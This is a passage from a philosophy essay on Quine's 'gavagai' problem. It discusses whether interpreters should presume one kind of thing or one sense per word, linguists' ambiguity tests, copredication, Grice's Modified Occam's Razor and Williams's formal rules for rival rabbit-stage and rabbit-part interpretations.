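So on this theory, interpreting "rabbit" as true of whole rabbits mixes kinds, while interpreting it as true of rabbit stages does not. Anyone who accepted the theory and applied the homogeneity presumption to both nouns and adjectives would have a reason to read "gavagai" as true of rabbit stages. Philosophers who think that the whole rabbit is present at every moment of its life can avoid this result by saying that "white" is true of the rabbit itself at some times and not at others. But an interpreter would have to settle that dispute before she could use homogeneity to defend the ordinary reading.

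### Reasons for presuming one kind

A natural defense of the presumption is based on Ockham's razor, the rule against positing more things than one needs. If simpler theories of the world are better, other things being equal, perhaps an interpretation that commits the speaker to fewer kinds of things is better too.

The razor is surprisingly hard to apply here. An undetached rabbit part needs a rabbit to be part of, so a speaker who says that there is one is also committed to rabbits. And any rabbit has undetached parts. The speaker's commitments are therefore the same whether "rabbit" is true of rabbits or of their parts. The mixed reading adds stages, but these are no extra commitment if everything that lasts consists of stages anyway. So the presumption can favor one interpretation over another only if it counts the kinds of things that the speaker's words apply to, rather than everything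 that must exist for his sentences to be true, and the razor doesn't apply to that number.

Philosophers also dispute whether the razor should count everything. Jonathan Schaffer proposes a revised rule, the Laser, under which only fundamental entities count against a theory, and whatever depends on them does not. In his main example, Esther has an excellent theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that 10 types of string make up all of Esther's particles. Feng's theory is plainly better, although it contains 110 types of thing and Esther's only 100, and Schaffer concludes that we should count only the strings. Baron and Tallant reply to this example in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*.

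Baron and Tallant answer that Feng's theory is also deeper, more unified and more elegant, and that these advantages can outweigh the ten extra types. They also give a case that counts against the Laser. Charlie's theory has 10 types of string that make up 100 types of particle. Zibeon's has the same 10 types of string but needs only 20 types of particle to explain the same things. Zibeon's theory seems better, but the Laser does not distinguish between the two.

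If Schaffer is right, the razor does not support the homogeneity presumption. Rabbits, ears, rabbit parts and ear stages presumably all depend on something more fundamental, so commitment to any of them would not count against an interpretation. If Baron and Tallant are right, commitment to stages can still count against an interpretation, at least for people who do not already believe in them.

Ease of learning might be a better defense. A child who has worked out that "rabbit" is true of lasting things has less to learn if "ear" works the same way. A comment on Gualtiero's blog post suggests that vision partly solves the "gavagai" problem, because the visual system has built-in assumptions about the world. If children see the world as made up of lasting objects, they will naturally take both words to apply to such objects.

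This argument seems a plausible explanation of why "rabbit" means rabbit, but it has little to do with the number of kinds. It favors lasting objects because they are what people see, and it would favor them even if the resulting interpretation used more kinds than its rivals. Children also learn words for jumps and bangs, so whatever helps them learn does not limit them to one kind of thing. The argument also applies only to speakers who see and learn roughly as humans do.

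A third defense starts from words like "white" and "soft", which speakers apply to both rabbits and ears. On the ordinary reading, one condition for "white" covers both. On the mixed reading, the interpreter needs two: an ear stage is white if the ear is white at that moment, and a rabbit part is white if it is part of a white rabbit. She cannot use the simpler condition that a rabbit part is white if its own surface is white, because that fails for Evans's brown rabbit with a white foot. If the language has twenty such words, she needs forty conditions where the ordinary interpreter needs twenty, and a third kind of thing could bring the total to sixty.

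The interpreter's best reply is that some words do have different conditions for different kinds of things. A long table extends a long way in space, and a long film takes a long time, but nobody infers that tables and films are the same kind of thing. A single condition, such as "extends far in some dimension", might cover both, but giving "long" two conditions would not be an outrageous mistake. However, she would need a similar excuse for nearly every adjective in the language, which counts against her interpretation.

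I think this is the strongest argument against the mixed reading, but it is an argument for fewer conditions for each word, and the number of kinds matters only because each new kind tends to bring new conditions. The same argument counts against reading every noun as true of parts, which uses only one kind of thing but still needs special conditions for "white".

### Lamps, flashes and passengers

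People talk about different kinds of things, such as brides and weddings, or honest people and honesty. An English speaker will never call anything "a lamp and a flash", because lamps last for years while flashes last for an instant. An interpreter who insisted on homogeneity would get at least one of these words wrong. The correct interpretation of "lamp" and "flash" has the same structure as the mixed reading of "rabbit" and "ear", and explains the speaker's refusal in the same way.

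The two cases differ in what else speakers say. Speakers say that flashes happen and that lamps get dusty and need repairs, but not the other way round. Rabbits and ears, by contrast, both grow, get cold and reach the age of three, and neither happens. This suggests a weaker presumption, that two nouns apply to the same kind of thing unless the speaker treats them differently. It gives the right result for lamps and flashes and still counts against the mixed reading. The rival interpreter can reply that "is three years old" has one condition for rabbit parts and another for ear stages, but the additional conditions then count against her interpretation.

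Some nouns are harder to classify. If Ana flies to Oslo in March and again in June, the airline adds two to the number of passengers it carried that year, although it carried only one person. One explanation is that "passenger" is true of stretches of people's lives, one for each journey, while "person" is true of people. But speakers also accept "A is a passenger and a dentist", so "dentist" would have to be true of some of these stretches too. Another explanation is that "passenger" is true of people, and the airline is counting journeys. This requires only one kind of thing, but gives up the simple rule that the number of passengers is the number of things "passenger" is true of. The preference for fewer kinds of things favors the second explanation, but choosing on that basis seems rash without looking at how people use the word elsewhere.

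### What the speaker believes in

Ockham's razor is a principle about what to believe about the world, and a further argument is needed to apply it to what an interpreter should think someone else believes. The eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that if chemists could explain everything without phlogiston, a substance that many of them thought burning things gave off, then it almost certainly did not exist. It does not follow that his opponents did not believe in it. A historian who reinterpreted their writings to remove phlogiston, because chemistry is simpler without it, would misunderstand them.

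Suppose a worshipper has names for twelve gods, sacrifices to each on a different day, and says that Hera is angry with Zeus. An interpreter could take all twelve names to refer to one god. "There are twelve gods" would then mean that the god has twelve aspects, and Hera's anger would be the god's displeasure, under one aspect, at what it does under another. Attributing belief in one god rather than twelve doesn't make this reading better, because the interpreter's theory posits the worshipper's beliefs and meanings, not the gods. The reading also needs more complicated rules for interpreting the worshipper's sentences, and it makes the separate sacrifices harder to understand.

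Lara Peñaranda (2011), in *Ontology*, discusses a pantheist who insists that by "cat" she means a cat with God in it. He thinks that a theory of her language should still treat "cat" as referring to cats, because this is the simpler way to state when her sentences are true. But he denies that the simpler theory shows what she believes in. In his view, meaning is public, whereas what a speaker takes to exist is a matter of private belief. Similarly, a Platonist, who believes in abstract properties, might say "Rabbits are small" to mean that smallness is present in rabbits. We can state the truth condition without mentioning smallness, even though the Platonist still believes in it.

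The word "private" seems too strong, because the pantheist presumably also says "God is in the cat" and may treat the cat with unusual respect. An interpreter who considers everything she says and does, as Lewis recommended, can use this evidence to attribute a belief in God to her without reinterpreting the word "cat". But Lara Peñaranda is right that the shortest account of when a speaker's sentences are true need not include everything she believes in.

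The principle of charity provides a more promising reason to apply the razor to a speaker's beliefs. If reasonable people avoid positing things they have no use for, and the speaker is probably reasonable, then he probably does not believe in momentary ears unless he has some use for them. This argument does not justify interpreting a polytheist as a monotheist, since everyone she trusts may have told her that there are twelve gods. It depends on what the interpreter knows about the speaker's evidence and interests, which fits the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that appeals to parsimony always rest on background assumptions about the particular subject.

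### Kinds, individuals and concepts

A polytheist believes in more gods than a monotheist does, but not in more kinds of things, since gods are all one kind. Whether her view is less economical therefore depends on whether we count kinds or individuals. Lewis cared about the number of kinds, while Daniel Nolan thinks we should also avoid positing more individuals of each kind than we need.

Counting individuals would favor the ordinary reading of "gavagai". If one rabbit spends a day in a hutch, "rabbit" is true of one thing there on the ordinary reading. It is true of a great many things if it refers to rabbit parts, and of one thing for every moment of the day if it refers to rabbit stages. Williams considers the complaint that the stage reading puts infinitely many rabbits in the hutch. He answers that a defender of Quine can use the compensating reading of "same". This gives the right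 answer to "How many rabbits?", though "rabbit" is still true of just as many stages. But it is hard to see why the number of stages should matter to an interpreter. The speaker does not have to learn about each stage separately, and he needs only one belief to think that there is a rabbit in the hutch.

One can also count concepts. Finocchiaro (2020), in *A Puzzle About Parsimony*, distinguishes the number of primitive (undefined) terms in a theory from the number of kinds of primitive terms. "Blue" and "periwinkle" belong to one kind, for instance, and "possibly" belongs to another. Many metaphysicians want fewer kinds of things and fewer kinds of primitive terms, but do not mind how many primitive terms each kind contains. A theory of parts and wholes could define "overlaps" using "is a part of", or the other way round, and it seems arbitrary to insist on either.

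Finocchiaro argues that this combination of views is unstable. He assumes Quine's criterion, on which a theory is committed to whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true. Suppose a theory includes the sentence "Some composite objects are larger than other composite objects". To avoid commitment to composite objects, which are things made of parts, we have to stop using the predicate "composite object". We might instead talk about simple particles "arranged composite-object-wise". So removing a kind of thing always means removing a predicate that commits us to it. If having fewer kinds of things makes a theory better because it makes the world's structure simpler, it is puzzling why having fewer primitive predicates would not also make the theory better.

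The total number of primitives need not fall, since "arranged composite-object-wise" has replaced "composite object". The new theory also needs a way to talk about several particles at once and, for a sentence such as "Some composite objects are in contact only with one another", about several groups of particles at once. Finocchiaro's claim is only about the predicates that carry commitments. Conversely, a theory can drop a primitive without removing any kind of thing, for example by defining "possibly" in terms of "necessarily" and "not".

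Finocchiaro considers three responses. We could reject Quine's criterion and say that a theory is committed only to whatever makes its sentences true, which might be particles even if the sentences mention tables. We could look for a principled difference between the primitives that matter and those that do not, but he doubts anyone has found one. He prefers to accept that the number of primitives matters, and admits he does not know how to choose between "overlaps" and "is a part of".

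His argument concerns theories of the fundamental nature of the world, and it does not carry over directly to interpretation. A metaphysician can drop "composite object" from her theory, but every interpretation of a speaker has to cover the same words, including "ear". An interpreter can economize only on the notions she uses to say what those words are true of.

| Reading of "rabbit" and "ear" | Kinds, if we divide things into lasting and momentary | Notions needed beyond "rabbit" and "ear" |
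| --- | --- | --- |
| whole rabbits and whole ears | one | none |
| parts of rabbits and parts of ears | one | part |
| stages of rabbits and stages of ears | one | stage |
| parts of rabbits and stages of ears | two | part and stage |

Counting notions therefore separates readings that tie when we count kinds. It favors the ordinary reading, partly because the interpreter's language already has short words for rabbits and ears. An interpreter whose language had a short word for rabbit stages but none for rabbits would need an extra notion to describe the ordinary reading.

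Williams's more detailed versions give a similar ranking. Interpreting "rabbit" in terms of stages requires a primitive relation that connects the stages of a single rabbit, and interpreting it in terms of parts requires another that connects the parts. But he points out that everyone in the debate needs some account of how stages make up a lasting object, so a defender of whole rabbits may also need the relation between stages in her theory of rabbits, even if she doesn't need it to interpret the word.

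## Inferring that a word has one meaning

An interpreter who mixes rabbit parts with ear stages has to give "white" two conditions where the ordinary interpreter needs one. This counts against her only if words normally have one meaning. The univocality presumption is the assumption that a word has one meaning in all its uses unless there is evidence of ambiguity. One argument for it is that speakers regularly accept inferences that are valid only if a certain word keeps its meaning throughout, so the word probably does.

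Here is a valid argument that uses the word "bank".

1. Every bank in town lends money.
2. The place where Omar works is a bank in town.
3. So the place where Omar works lends money.

An English speaker who accepts "Every bank in town lends money" and "A certain business is a bank in town" will accept that the business lends money. She may well also accept "The grassy slope by the river is a bank in town", but she will deny that the slope lends money. The two arguments have the same form, so if "bank" had only one meaning, she would have to accept the second conclusion or give up a premise. Her refusal to do either is evidence that the word has at least two meanings. Inferences with "rabbit" provide no such evidence, because people who think that every rabbit has lungs will conclude that a particular rabbit has lungs, whether it lives in a hutch, a field or a laboratory.

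The strength of this evidence depends on which arguments the interpreter has heard. Omar might use "bank" in thousands of good arguments about finance without mentioning a river, even though he knows both meanings. So she needs arguments that connect the uses she suspects differ in meaning.

A radical interpreter also has to decide what to count as a meaning. Alston points out in *How does one tell whether a word has one, several or many senses?* that the answer depends on what it is for a word to have a meaning. If meanings are ideas in the mind, she has to look for something different than if they are patterns of stimulus and response. She would naturally count conditions of application. She cannot reduce the two conditions for "bank" to one by writing "is a financial institution or the side of a river", since "or" can join any two conditions.

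### Changes of meaning that do no harm

Wakefield also objected to Fodor's reliance on conjoined predicates to rule out ambiguity. Suppose a rival interpreter takes "rabbit" to be true of rabbit parts in a simple sentence such as "Flopsy is a rabbit", but of whole rabbits in a sentence that joins two nouns with "and". She treats other nouns the same way, and also changes what the name refers to.

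| Sentence | What it means on the rival interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| "Flopsy is a rabbit" | Flopsy's head is part of a rabbit |
| "Flopsy is a pet" | Flopsy's head is part of a pet |
| "Flopsy is a rabbit and a pet" | Flopsy, the whole animal, is a rabbit and a pet |
| "Flopsy is a rabbit and an ear" | Flopsy, the whole animal, is a rabbit and an ear |

Nothing is both a whole rabbit and an ear, so she correctly predicts that the speaker will reject the last sentence. The speaker will also infer "Flopsy is a rabbit and a pet" from the two simpler sentences, and this inference never leads from truth to falsehood on her interpretation either. Strictly speaking, it is an equivocation, because the words change meaning between the premises and the conclusion, but the changes always compensate for each other. Similarly, a bookkeeper who writes prices in pounds on one page and in pence on the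 next will get every total right if she always converts.

The argument for univocality began with inferences that are "valid only if" a word keeps its meaning. Under the rival interpretation, the same inferences are safe even though the word changes meaning, so the speaker's willingness to make them cannot show that the rival is wrong. As Wakefield rightly objects, an interpreter who assumes that "rabbit" means the same inside a conjunction as it does alone is relying on the univocality presumption rather than testing it.

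The argument isn't circular, though, if we treat it as being about which interpretation better explains the speaker's behavior. The ordinary interpretation has one condition for each noun, while the rival has two and a rule about when to switch between them. The only reason for adding the rule is to hide the difference. A field linguist who thinks that simplicity is any guide to meaning therefore has a reason to reject the rival. Fodor can't appeal to this reason, just as he can't appeal to the homogeneity presumption.

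Some words do change meaning with the grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) compares "John picked up more guitars than Sarah" with "John picked up more guitar than Sarah". The second might be true after somebody has put several guitars through a grinder. Neither sentence implies the other. If Sarah picked up three small pieces of guitar and John picked up one large piece, the second sentence is true but the first is not. An interpreter can therefore detect this change of meaning from the inferences speakers refuse to draw. The rival's change of meaning has no such effect on what speakers infer, which is a good reason not to posit it unless something else in the language requires it.

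### How linguists test for ambiguity

Linguists have a practical version of the same problem. The classic discussion, *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock 1975), distinguishes ambiguity from lack of specification. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous, since it could be about a bird or a quick movement. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, but nobody thinks that "sister" therefore has two meanings. Showing that a sentence fits two different situations is therefore not enough to show that it is ambiguous.

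One test of whether a word has one meaning is to both affirm and deny it of the same thing. "That bank isn't a bank" could be true of a riverside, though awkward to say. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, even though some aunts are sisters of one's mother and others are sisters of one's father.

Another kind of test uses an expression once where a longer sentence would repeat it. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it quickly or that he threw it to the ground. If "tossed down" had one meaning covering both actions, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" could describe one man eating his lunch and the other throwing his to the ground. Zwicky and Sadock find that it can't, except as a joke, and conclude that the phrase is ambiguous.

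"She left in a rage and a taxi" sounds odd, an effect linguists call zeugma. She can leave in a rage, and she can leave in a taxi, but a single "in" apparently cannot introduce both an emotion and a vehicle. This could mean that "in" has two meanings, but there are other possible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar joke, that somebody is "in therapy and the Mafia", and suggests that "in" might have one very general meaning, with different objects requiring different sorts of containment. Some of the oddness may also come from the abrupt change of subject. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* (Liebesman and Magidor, 2022) gives the example "War and Peace is well-written as is my last e-mail", which is odd although nobody would blame an ambiguity in "well-written". Even when "in" is repeated, "She left in a rage and in a taxi" still sounds slightly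 comic, which suggests that sharing one "in" was only part of the problem.

Zwicky and Sadock use this check to deal with metaphors. "Irving has jumped into a pit of alligators and so has Gebhardt" cannot mean that Irving has done something risky and that Gebhardt is among actual alligators. Taken at face value, the test would show that every sentence has another literal meaning for each of its metaphorical uses. But the mixed reading is missing even when the speaker says in full that "Gebhardt has jumped into a pit of alligators". Their explanation is that listeners expect a speaker who has started speaking nonliterally to continue doing so.

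The tests also miss some ambiguities. Dictionaries give "dog" a general meaning, which covers all dogs, and a narrower one, which covers only males. Suppose I say "I saw a dog and so did Harold", meaning a male dog in my case and any dog in his. Whenever that is true, the sentence is also true with the general meaning both times, so no situation will reveal whether the mixed reading is available. Similarly, "rabbit part" covers everything that "rabbit" covers if a whole rabbit counts as a part of itself, as it does in most formal theories of parts. A test that cannot detect the two meanings of "dog" would then have trouble detecting the two meanings that the rival gives to "rabbit".

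Judgments of oddness also vary with small changes of wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds wrong, whereas "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking although yellowed with age" sounds fine. And people disagree about some of the cases that matter most to philosophers. Gilbert Ryle thought that saying that prime numbers, Wednesdays and navies all exist would be a poor joke, and took this as a sign that "exist" has several senses. Few philosophers now hear the joke. (Whether two speakers whose words for "there is" follow the same rules must mean the same by them is a separate dispute.)

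### Heavy books with good arguments

Judy's dissertation is one of many puzzling cases of what linguists call copredication, which means applying predicates suited to different kinds of things to a single noun. "The book is heavy and well argued" is an ordinary sentence, but "heavy" describes a copy and "well argued" describes a text.

It is natural to give "book" two senses, one for a physical copy and one for the work it contains. In *Copredication and Property Inheritance*, Liebesman and Magidor say that they have different books on their shelves, since only one of their two copies of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* has embarrassing student notes in the margins, but that they have both studied the same book. In *The Copredication Argument*, Collins imagines that Bill memorized every book in the library and then burned them. Bill had to burn every copy, but he did not have to memorize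 two identical copies separately.

On this view, the sense of "book" changes partway through "The book is heavy and well argued" without making the sentence sound odd. A sentence that used "bank" to mean both a riverside and a business would sound odd. But Collins notes that one sentence can say that a financial bank received a government bailout and refurbished its queuing area, although an institution could close all its buildings and still be the same bank. Linguists call a word polysemous if it has several related senses. If a polysemous word can be used in two senses at once without sounding odd, a speaker who accepts the sentence about the book has given us no evidence that "book" has one meaning.

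This would weaken the univocality presumption, because the meanings that a rival interpreter gives to "rabbit" are closely related. If "rabbit" could mean both whole rabbits and their parts, it would be far more like "book" than like "bank", which can mean a riverside or a lender, so we should not expect the ambiguity to produce oddness.

Anyone who accepts this account must still explain why some combinations sound normal and others don't. The philosophers Marina Ortega-Andrés and Agustín Vicente suggest that certain related senses become active together, so that choosing one does not suppress the others. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, objects that this cannot explain the difference between the acceptable "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" and the unacceptable "The school caught fire when visiting the museum". Both sentences seem to need a building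 and a group of people. Liu proposes instead that a sentence sounds bad when the scenes we imagine to understand it conflict. More recently, Collins has argued that the acceptable sentences are zeugmatic too, and that we fail to notice.

One can instead keep a single sense and find a suitable object for it. Matthew Gotham takes a book to be a composite of a physical copy and a text, which has the weight of its copy and the arguments of its text. "Book" then means the same thing throughout the sentence. But this avoids a second sense by adding a kind of thing, so the univocality presumption and the preference for fewer kinds of things support different interpretations. Gotham must also explain why three copies of *War and Peace* can count as either three books or one.

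Liebesman and Magidor think no composite is needed, because one ordinary object can have properties of both sorts. In *Property Versatility and Copredication* (2025), they begin with a light-blue scarf and a dark-blue gemstone, which are both blue although they are different kinds of objects and blue in different ways. They argue that many other properties are more versatile than philosophers have assumed. For instance, a novel can be on the shelf because a copy of it is, so "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" can be about the novel alone. Liebesman and Magidor (2026) defend this view again and argue that the lessons usually drawn from copredication are mistaken.

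| What explains "The book is heavy and well argued" | Does accepting the sentence show that "book" has one sense in it? | What the explanation adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two senses of "book" | no | a reason why the sentence doesn't sound odd |
| one complex object | yes | composites of copies and texts |
| one object with both sorts of property | yes | several ways of having the same property |

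A "yes" in this table applies only to the sentence in question. When three copies of *War and Peace* are on the shelf, "Exactly one book is on the shelf" has a true reading and a false one, and Liebesman and Magidor take this as a sign that "book" has more than one reading. They also note that "The book on the shelf is red and was printed in millions of copies" sounds wrong, although each half can be true alone. They conclude that an acceptable conjunction shows at most that a word has one sense on that occasion, and that an odd conjunction is evidence, but not proof, that the word has more than one sense overall.

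If properties are as versatile as they say, the stage interpreter can deny that "three years old" needs an extra condition on her interpretation. She can say that a stage is three years old in its own way, just as a novel is on the shelf in its own way. The cases may differ because people who talk about books also distinguish texts from copies in other ways, for example by counting them separately. Nothing that speakers say about rabbits seems to require distinguishing rabbits from their stages.

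### Grice's rule

The British philosopher Paul Grice turned the univocality presumption into a general rule, which he called Modified Occam's Razor: "Senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity." A more careful version appears in a paper abstract that Speranza (2017) reposted under the title *Grice's Modified Occam's Razor*. According to this version, when people regularly use an expression in several ways, we should, other things being equal, suppose it has one meaning and explain some of the uses by what speakers are trying to get across.

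"I got drunk and I drove home" suggests that the drinking came first. One theory is that "and" sometimes means "and then". Grice thought that it always means plain "and", and that listeners work out the order because they expect a cooperative speaker to tell a story in order. He called such a suggestion a conversational implicature. The speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradicting herself, which supports his view. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her addition might instead tell us which of two meanings she had in mind, as "the kind with wings" would after "bat". If so, both theories explain why she can add it, and we need the rule to choose between them.

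Kripke used similar reasoning against Keith Donnellan, who had distinguished two uses of descriptions such as "the man in the corner". A speaker might use the phrase for whoever is in the corner, or for a particular person she has noticed, who may be standing somewhere else. Kripke compared this with two people who see Jones in the distance, mistake him for Smith, and say that Smith is raking leaves. They are talking about Jones, but nobody thinks that "Smith" has a second meaning on which it names Jones. If we can explain their remark by distinguishing what a word refers to from what a speaker has in mind, we can explain Donnellan's cases the same way. Kripke complained that positing ambiguities to escape a counterexample is "the lazy man's approach in philosophy".

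He also proposed testing for ambiguity by comparing languages. The two meanings of "bank" share a word more or less by accident, so we would expect many other languages to have separate words for them. If every language used the same word for two supposed meanings, that would be evidence for a single meaning. Liu describes two problems with this test. Another language may have separate words where the English word is not ambiguous, as Mandarin does for a father's mother and a mother's mother, who are both "grandmother" in English. And some patterns of related senses may be universal, so that a word with two meanings would be ambiguous in every language.

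### Why a second sense might be costly

It is not obvious why having fewer senses should make a theory of somebody's language more likely to be true. The philosopher Thomas Bontly defends Grice's rule by appealing to how children learn words. He supposes that a child who has learned one meaning for a word is slow to give it another, and does so only when the first meaning cannot make sense of what people are saying. A child who can already work out that "I got drunk and I drove home" suggests an order of events has no reason to learn "and then" as a second meaning of "and". She will probably grow up without it, and so will everyone who learns the language as she does. Bontly cites experimental findings in support of these assumptions about learning.

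This argument is better than a general appeal to economy because it connects the number of senses with something that happens to speakers. It also answers an objection based on a distinction in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. When one hypothesis is enough to explain an event, we follow a "razor of silence" if we don't assert a further hypothesis, and a "razor of denial" if we prefer the view that the further hypothesis is false. Explaining every use of "and" with one meaning would ordinarily justify only silence about a second. Under Grice's rule, we conclude that there is no second meaning, and that conclusion is reasonable if children avoid learning meanings they don't need.

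The defense applies less well to closely related senses. Children who know that "chicken" can mean both the animal and its meat may find it easy to understand "lamb" in the same two ways. Liu reports that related senses often make each other easier to access, while unrelated meanings of a word compete. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues more generally that what people find easy to learn depends on the representations and mental operations they start with, and has little to do with formal complexity. If a second sense takes almost no extra effort to learn, we cannot assume that the learner will do without it. The defense also depends on facts about human children, so anyone interpreting a different sort of learner would have to check whether it has the same bias.

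A further objection is that a meaning which started as an inference can become part of the language. Smith and Goodman model this process mathematically in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*. "Deadline", for example, once meant a line that prisoners crossed at risk of their lives. We could still work out the modern meaning from the old one as a metaphor, but people plainly do not do this each time they use the word. If we applied Grice's rule strictly, we would have to conclude that they do. Michael Devitt argues similarly against Kripke that both uses of descriptions are regular and conventional, as we would expect if both were meanings.

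The rule is also controversial where philosophers rely on it most. Some philosophers think that the standard for "knowing" changes with the conversation, so that Hana knows where her car is until somebody mentions thieves. *Grice's razor* (2007) explains such changes by implicature, on the ground that this is more economical than making the meaning of "knows" depend on context. Davis (2013), in *Grice's Razor and Epistemic Invariantism*, replies that arguments of this kind have all the problems he identified in Grice's rule fifteen years earlier.

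Whether the rule makes a theory simpler depends partly on what replaces the second sense. A listener who knows only one meaning of "and" doesn't have to choose between two, but does have to infer the rest. Grice's defenders can say that this inference requires nothing extra, because people have to work out each other's intentions anyway. But general principles of cooperation often predict too little. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Peter picked the lock. He learned how from Jason" suggests that Jason's lesson explains Peter's success. If we join the sentences with "and", the lesson seems, strangely, to come after the lock-picking. The principle that speakers should be relevant does not explain the difference. A Gricean has to add a more specific principle, and the resulting theory may be no shorter than one in which "and" has two meanings.

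A rival interpreter of "gavagai" could use the rule too. She might give "rabbit" one meaning everywhere, true of rabbit parts, and say that "A is a rabbit and an ear" is true of an ear but misleading. This avoids a second sense, but she has to explain why the sentence is misleading. People can normally cancel an implicature, as in "Some of the guests have left, and in fact all of them have". If the sentence about the ear were merely misleading, a speaker should be able to add something that makes it acceptable, and the interpreter would have to find that addition. She would also need a similar explanation for "a leg and a tail" and for every other pair of nouns that speakers refuse to combine.

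## Rebuilding the rival interpretations in full

The dispute over "gavagai" has mostly proceeded one phrase at a time. Evans tries a condition for "white" and finds a rabbit for which it fails, Hookway mends the condition, and someone raises the case of sheets of paper. This can't settle much, because Evans could refute only the conditions he thought of, and a repair that works for "white rabbit" might fail for "Two rabbits were running" without anyone noticing. Saying that "rabbit" is true of rabbit stages explains only one word. An interpreter who wants to predict what speakers will say also needs rules for "was", "two" and "there is" that all work together.

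Williams points out that nobody had written out such rules in detail for Quine's readings. He writes them out for a fragment of English with names, predicates, "and", "not", "there is" and phrases that shift the time or place under discussion. He wants to find out where the resulting theories disagree. He does not try to prove that they agree about every sentence, and doubts that anyone could.

Two of the theories are about how things last through time. On the first, things are spread out over time, so a candle that is straight in the morning and bent in the afternoon has a straight part and a bent part. On the second, held by Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, the candle is a momentary stage, which was straight because it has a straight counterpart in the morning. Quine offered this stage reading as an oddity, but they defend it as an account of what people ordinarily talk about. Nobody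 had published a similar view about parts of rabbits, so Williams adapted a draft by Wolfgang Schwarz.

The rival theories assume that past things are as real as present ones and that rabbits have stages and point-sized parts. Philosophers who think that a rabbit is wholly present at every moment of its life cannot rule out these theories on that ground alone. If they also believe in stages, they still have to explain why "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than stages.

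### The rules

Here ref(n) is whatever the name n refers to, and ext(F) is the extension of the predicate F. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", and ⇔ means "if and only if". Williams also makes truth relative to possible worlds, but in the same way in all three theories.

In the whole-rabbit theory, "rabbit" is true of four-dimensional objects that stretch from a rabbit's birth to its death. Following Josh Parsons, Williams divides predicates into kind words and state words. Kind words, such as "rabbit" and "chair", apply to a thing as long as it exists. State words, such as "running" and "green", can apply at one time and not at another, and the theory takes them to be true of stages.

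- "n is F" is true at t ⇔ F is a kind word and ref(n) ∈ ext(F), or F is a state word and the stage of ref(n) at t ∈ ext(F).
- "There is an x such that φ(x)" is true at t ⇔ "φ(c)" is true at t for some choice of ref(c) that exists at t, where c is a new name.
- "At t′, φ" is true at t ⇔ "φ" is true at t′.

"Flopsy is a rabbit" is true if the long object Flopsy is one of the rabbits. "Flopsy is running" is true at noon if Flopsy's noon stage is one of the running stages. To evaluate "there is", we give a temporary name to something that exists at the time and check whether the rest of the sentence is true of it. "At eleven o'clock" changes the time at which we evaluate what follows.

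In the stage theory, "rabbit" is true of momentary stages, and names refer to stages too. The rule for "there is" stays the same, but the other two change.

- "n is F" is true at t ⇔ ref(n) ∈ ext(F).
- "At t′, φ(n)" is true at t ⇔ "φ(m)" is true at t′ for some choice of ref(m) that exists at t′ and for which Ct(ref(n), ref(m)).

Predication is now simpler, since both sorts of predicate are true of stages. But if "Flopsy" refers to a noon stage, nothing called "Flopsy" exists at eleven. The second rule therefore replaces the noon stage with an eleven o'clock counterpart. Ct, the temporal counterpart relation, holds between two stages when they belong to the same rabbit.

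The part theory uses point-sized parts of stages, which Williams calls dots, and makes truth relative to a place as well as a time. It keeps the stage theory's rules for predication and for "at t′". "There is" now ranges over things that exist at a given time and place, and the theory adds one new rule.

- "At p′, φ(n)" is true at t and p ⇔ "φ(m)" is true at t and p′ for some choice of ref(m) that exists at p′ and for which Cp(ref(n), ref(m)).

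Cp holds between two dots when they are parts of the same rabbit at the same time. A rabbit can then be black at one place and white at another because a dot has black counterparts at the first place and white ones at the second. For convenience, Williams pretends that points have colors. Quine's undetached parts included whole ears and feet, and Williams says that covering these would require mixing the part theory with the whole-rabbit theory. The rule for "there is" would also need loosening to handle "There are two rabbits", since presumably only one dot can occupy a point. Williams sees no difficulty in loosening the corresponding rule for times.

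### What holds a rabbit together

The rules treat certain stages as counterparts without specifying what makes them so. The counterpart relation might be a causal connection between earlier and later stages or some kind of resemblance, or it might not rest on anything more basic. It might also depend on the conversation. Resemblance will not help much with Cp, since a dot in one rabbit's nose probably has more in common with a dot in another rabbit's nose than with one in its own foot. Williams doesn't choose among these accounts, because a defender of Quine needs only one that works.

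The extra relations supply a grouping that the whole-rabbit theory gets from its objects. In that theory, ext("rabbit") contains one object for each rabbit, which already groups that rabbit's stages together. In the stage theory, ext("rabbit") contains the stages of every rabbit but doesn't show which belong to the same one, so the theory needs Ct to group them. The part theory also divides the stages into parts, so it needs Cp to group the parts of each stage.

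### A rabbit that stops running

Suppose a rabbit stopped running at 11:58 and it is now noon. On the stage theory, "A rabbit was running and is now still" is true for the following reasons.

1. "There is" lets us pick any stage that exists at noon. We pick one of this rabbit's stages and call it c.
2. c is a member of ext("rabbit") and of ext("still").
3. "Was running" takes us to some earlier time, say 11:57. c does not exist then, so we need a counterpart that does, and we call it m.
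4. m is a member of ext("running").

No stage is both running and still, and none has to be for the sentence to be true. If a different rabbit had been running at 11:57 while this one slept, the runner's stages would not be counterparts of c, and the sentence would be false of this rabbit. The whole-rabbit theory gives the same answer, based on two stages of one object that extends through time.

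In Evans's example, a rabbit drops dead in mid-stride, so there is no rabbit stage at noon to start from. Richard (1997) replies that "A rabbit was running" has two readings, just as "The president was a Republican" can be about whoever is president now or whoever was president then.

- Was (there is an x such that x is a rabbit and x is running).
- There is an x such that x is a rabbit and was (x is running).

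Only the second reading requires a rabbit stage that exists now, so the dead rabbit makes the first reading true. Wright made essentially the same reply. Richard admits that this reply requires "was" to apply to something like a sentence, whereas Evans had attached it to adjectives, but he considers the difference a question of grammar rather than meaning. It doesn't seem to put the stage theory at a disadvantage to its rivals, because every interpreter has to account for both readings of the sentence about the president.

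### Reading *War and Peace*

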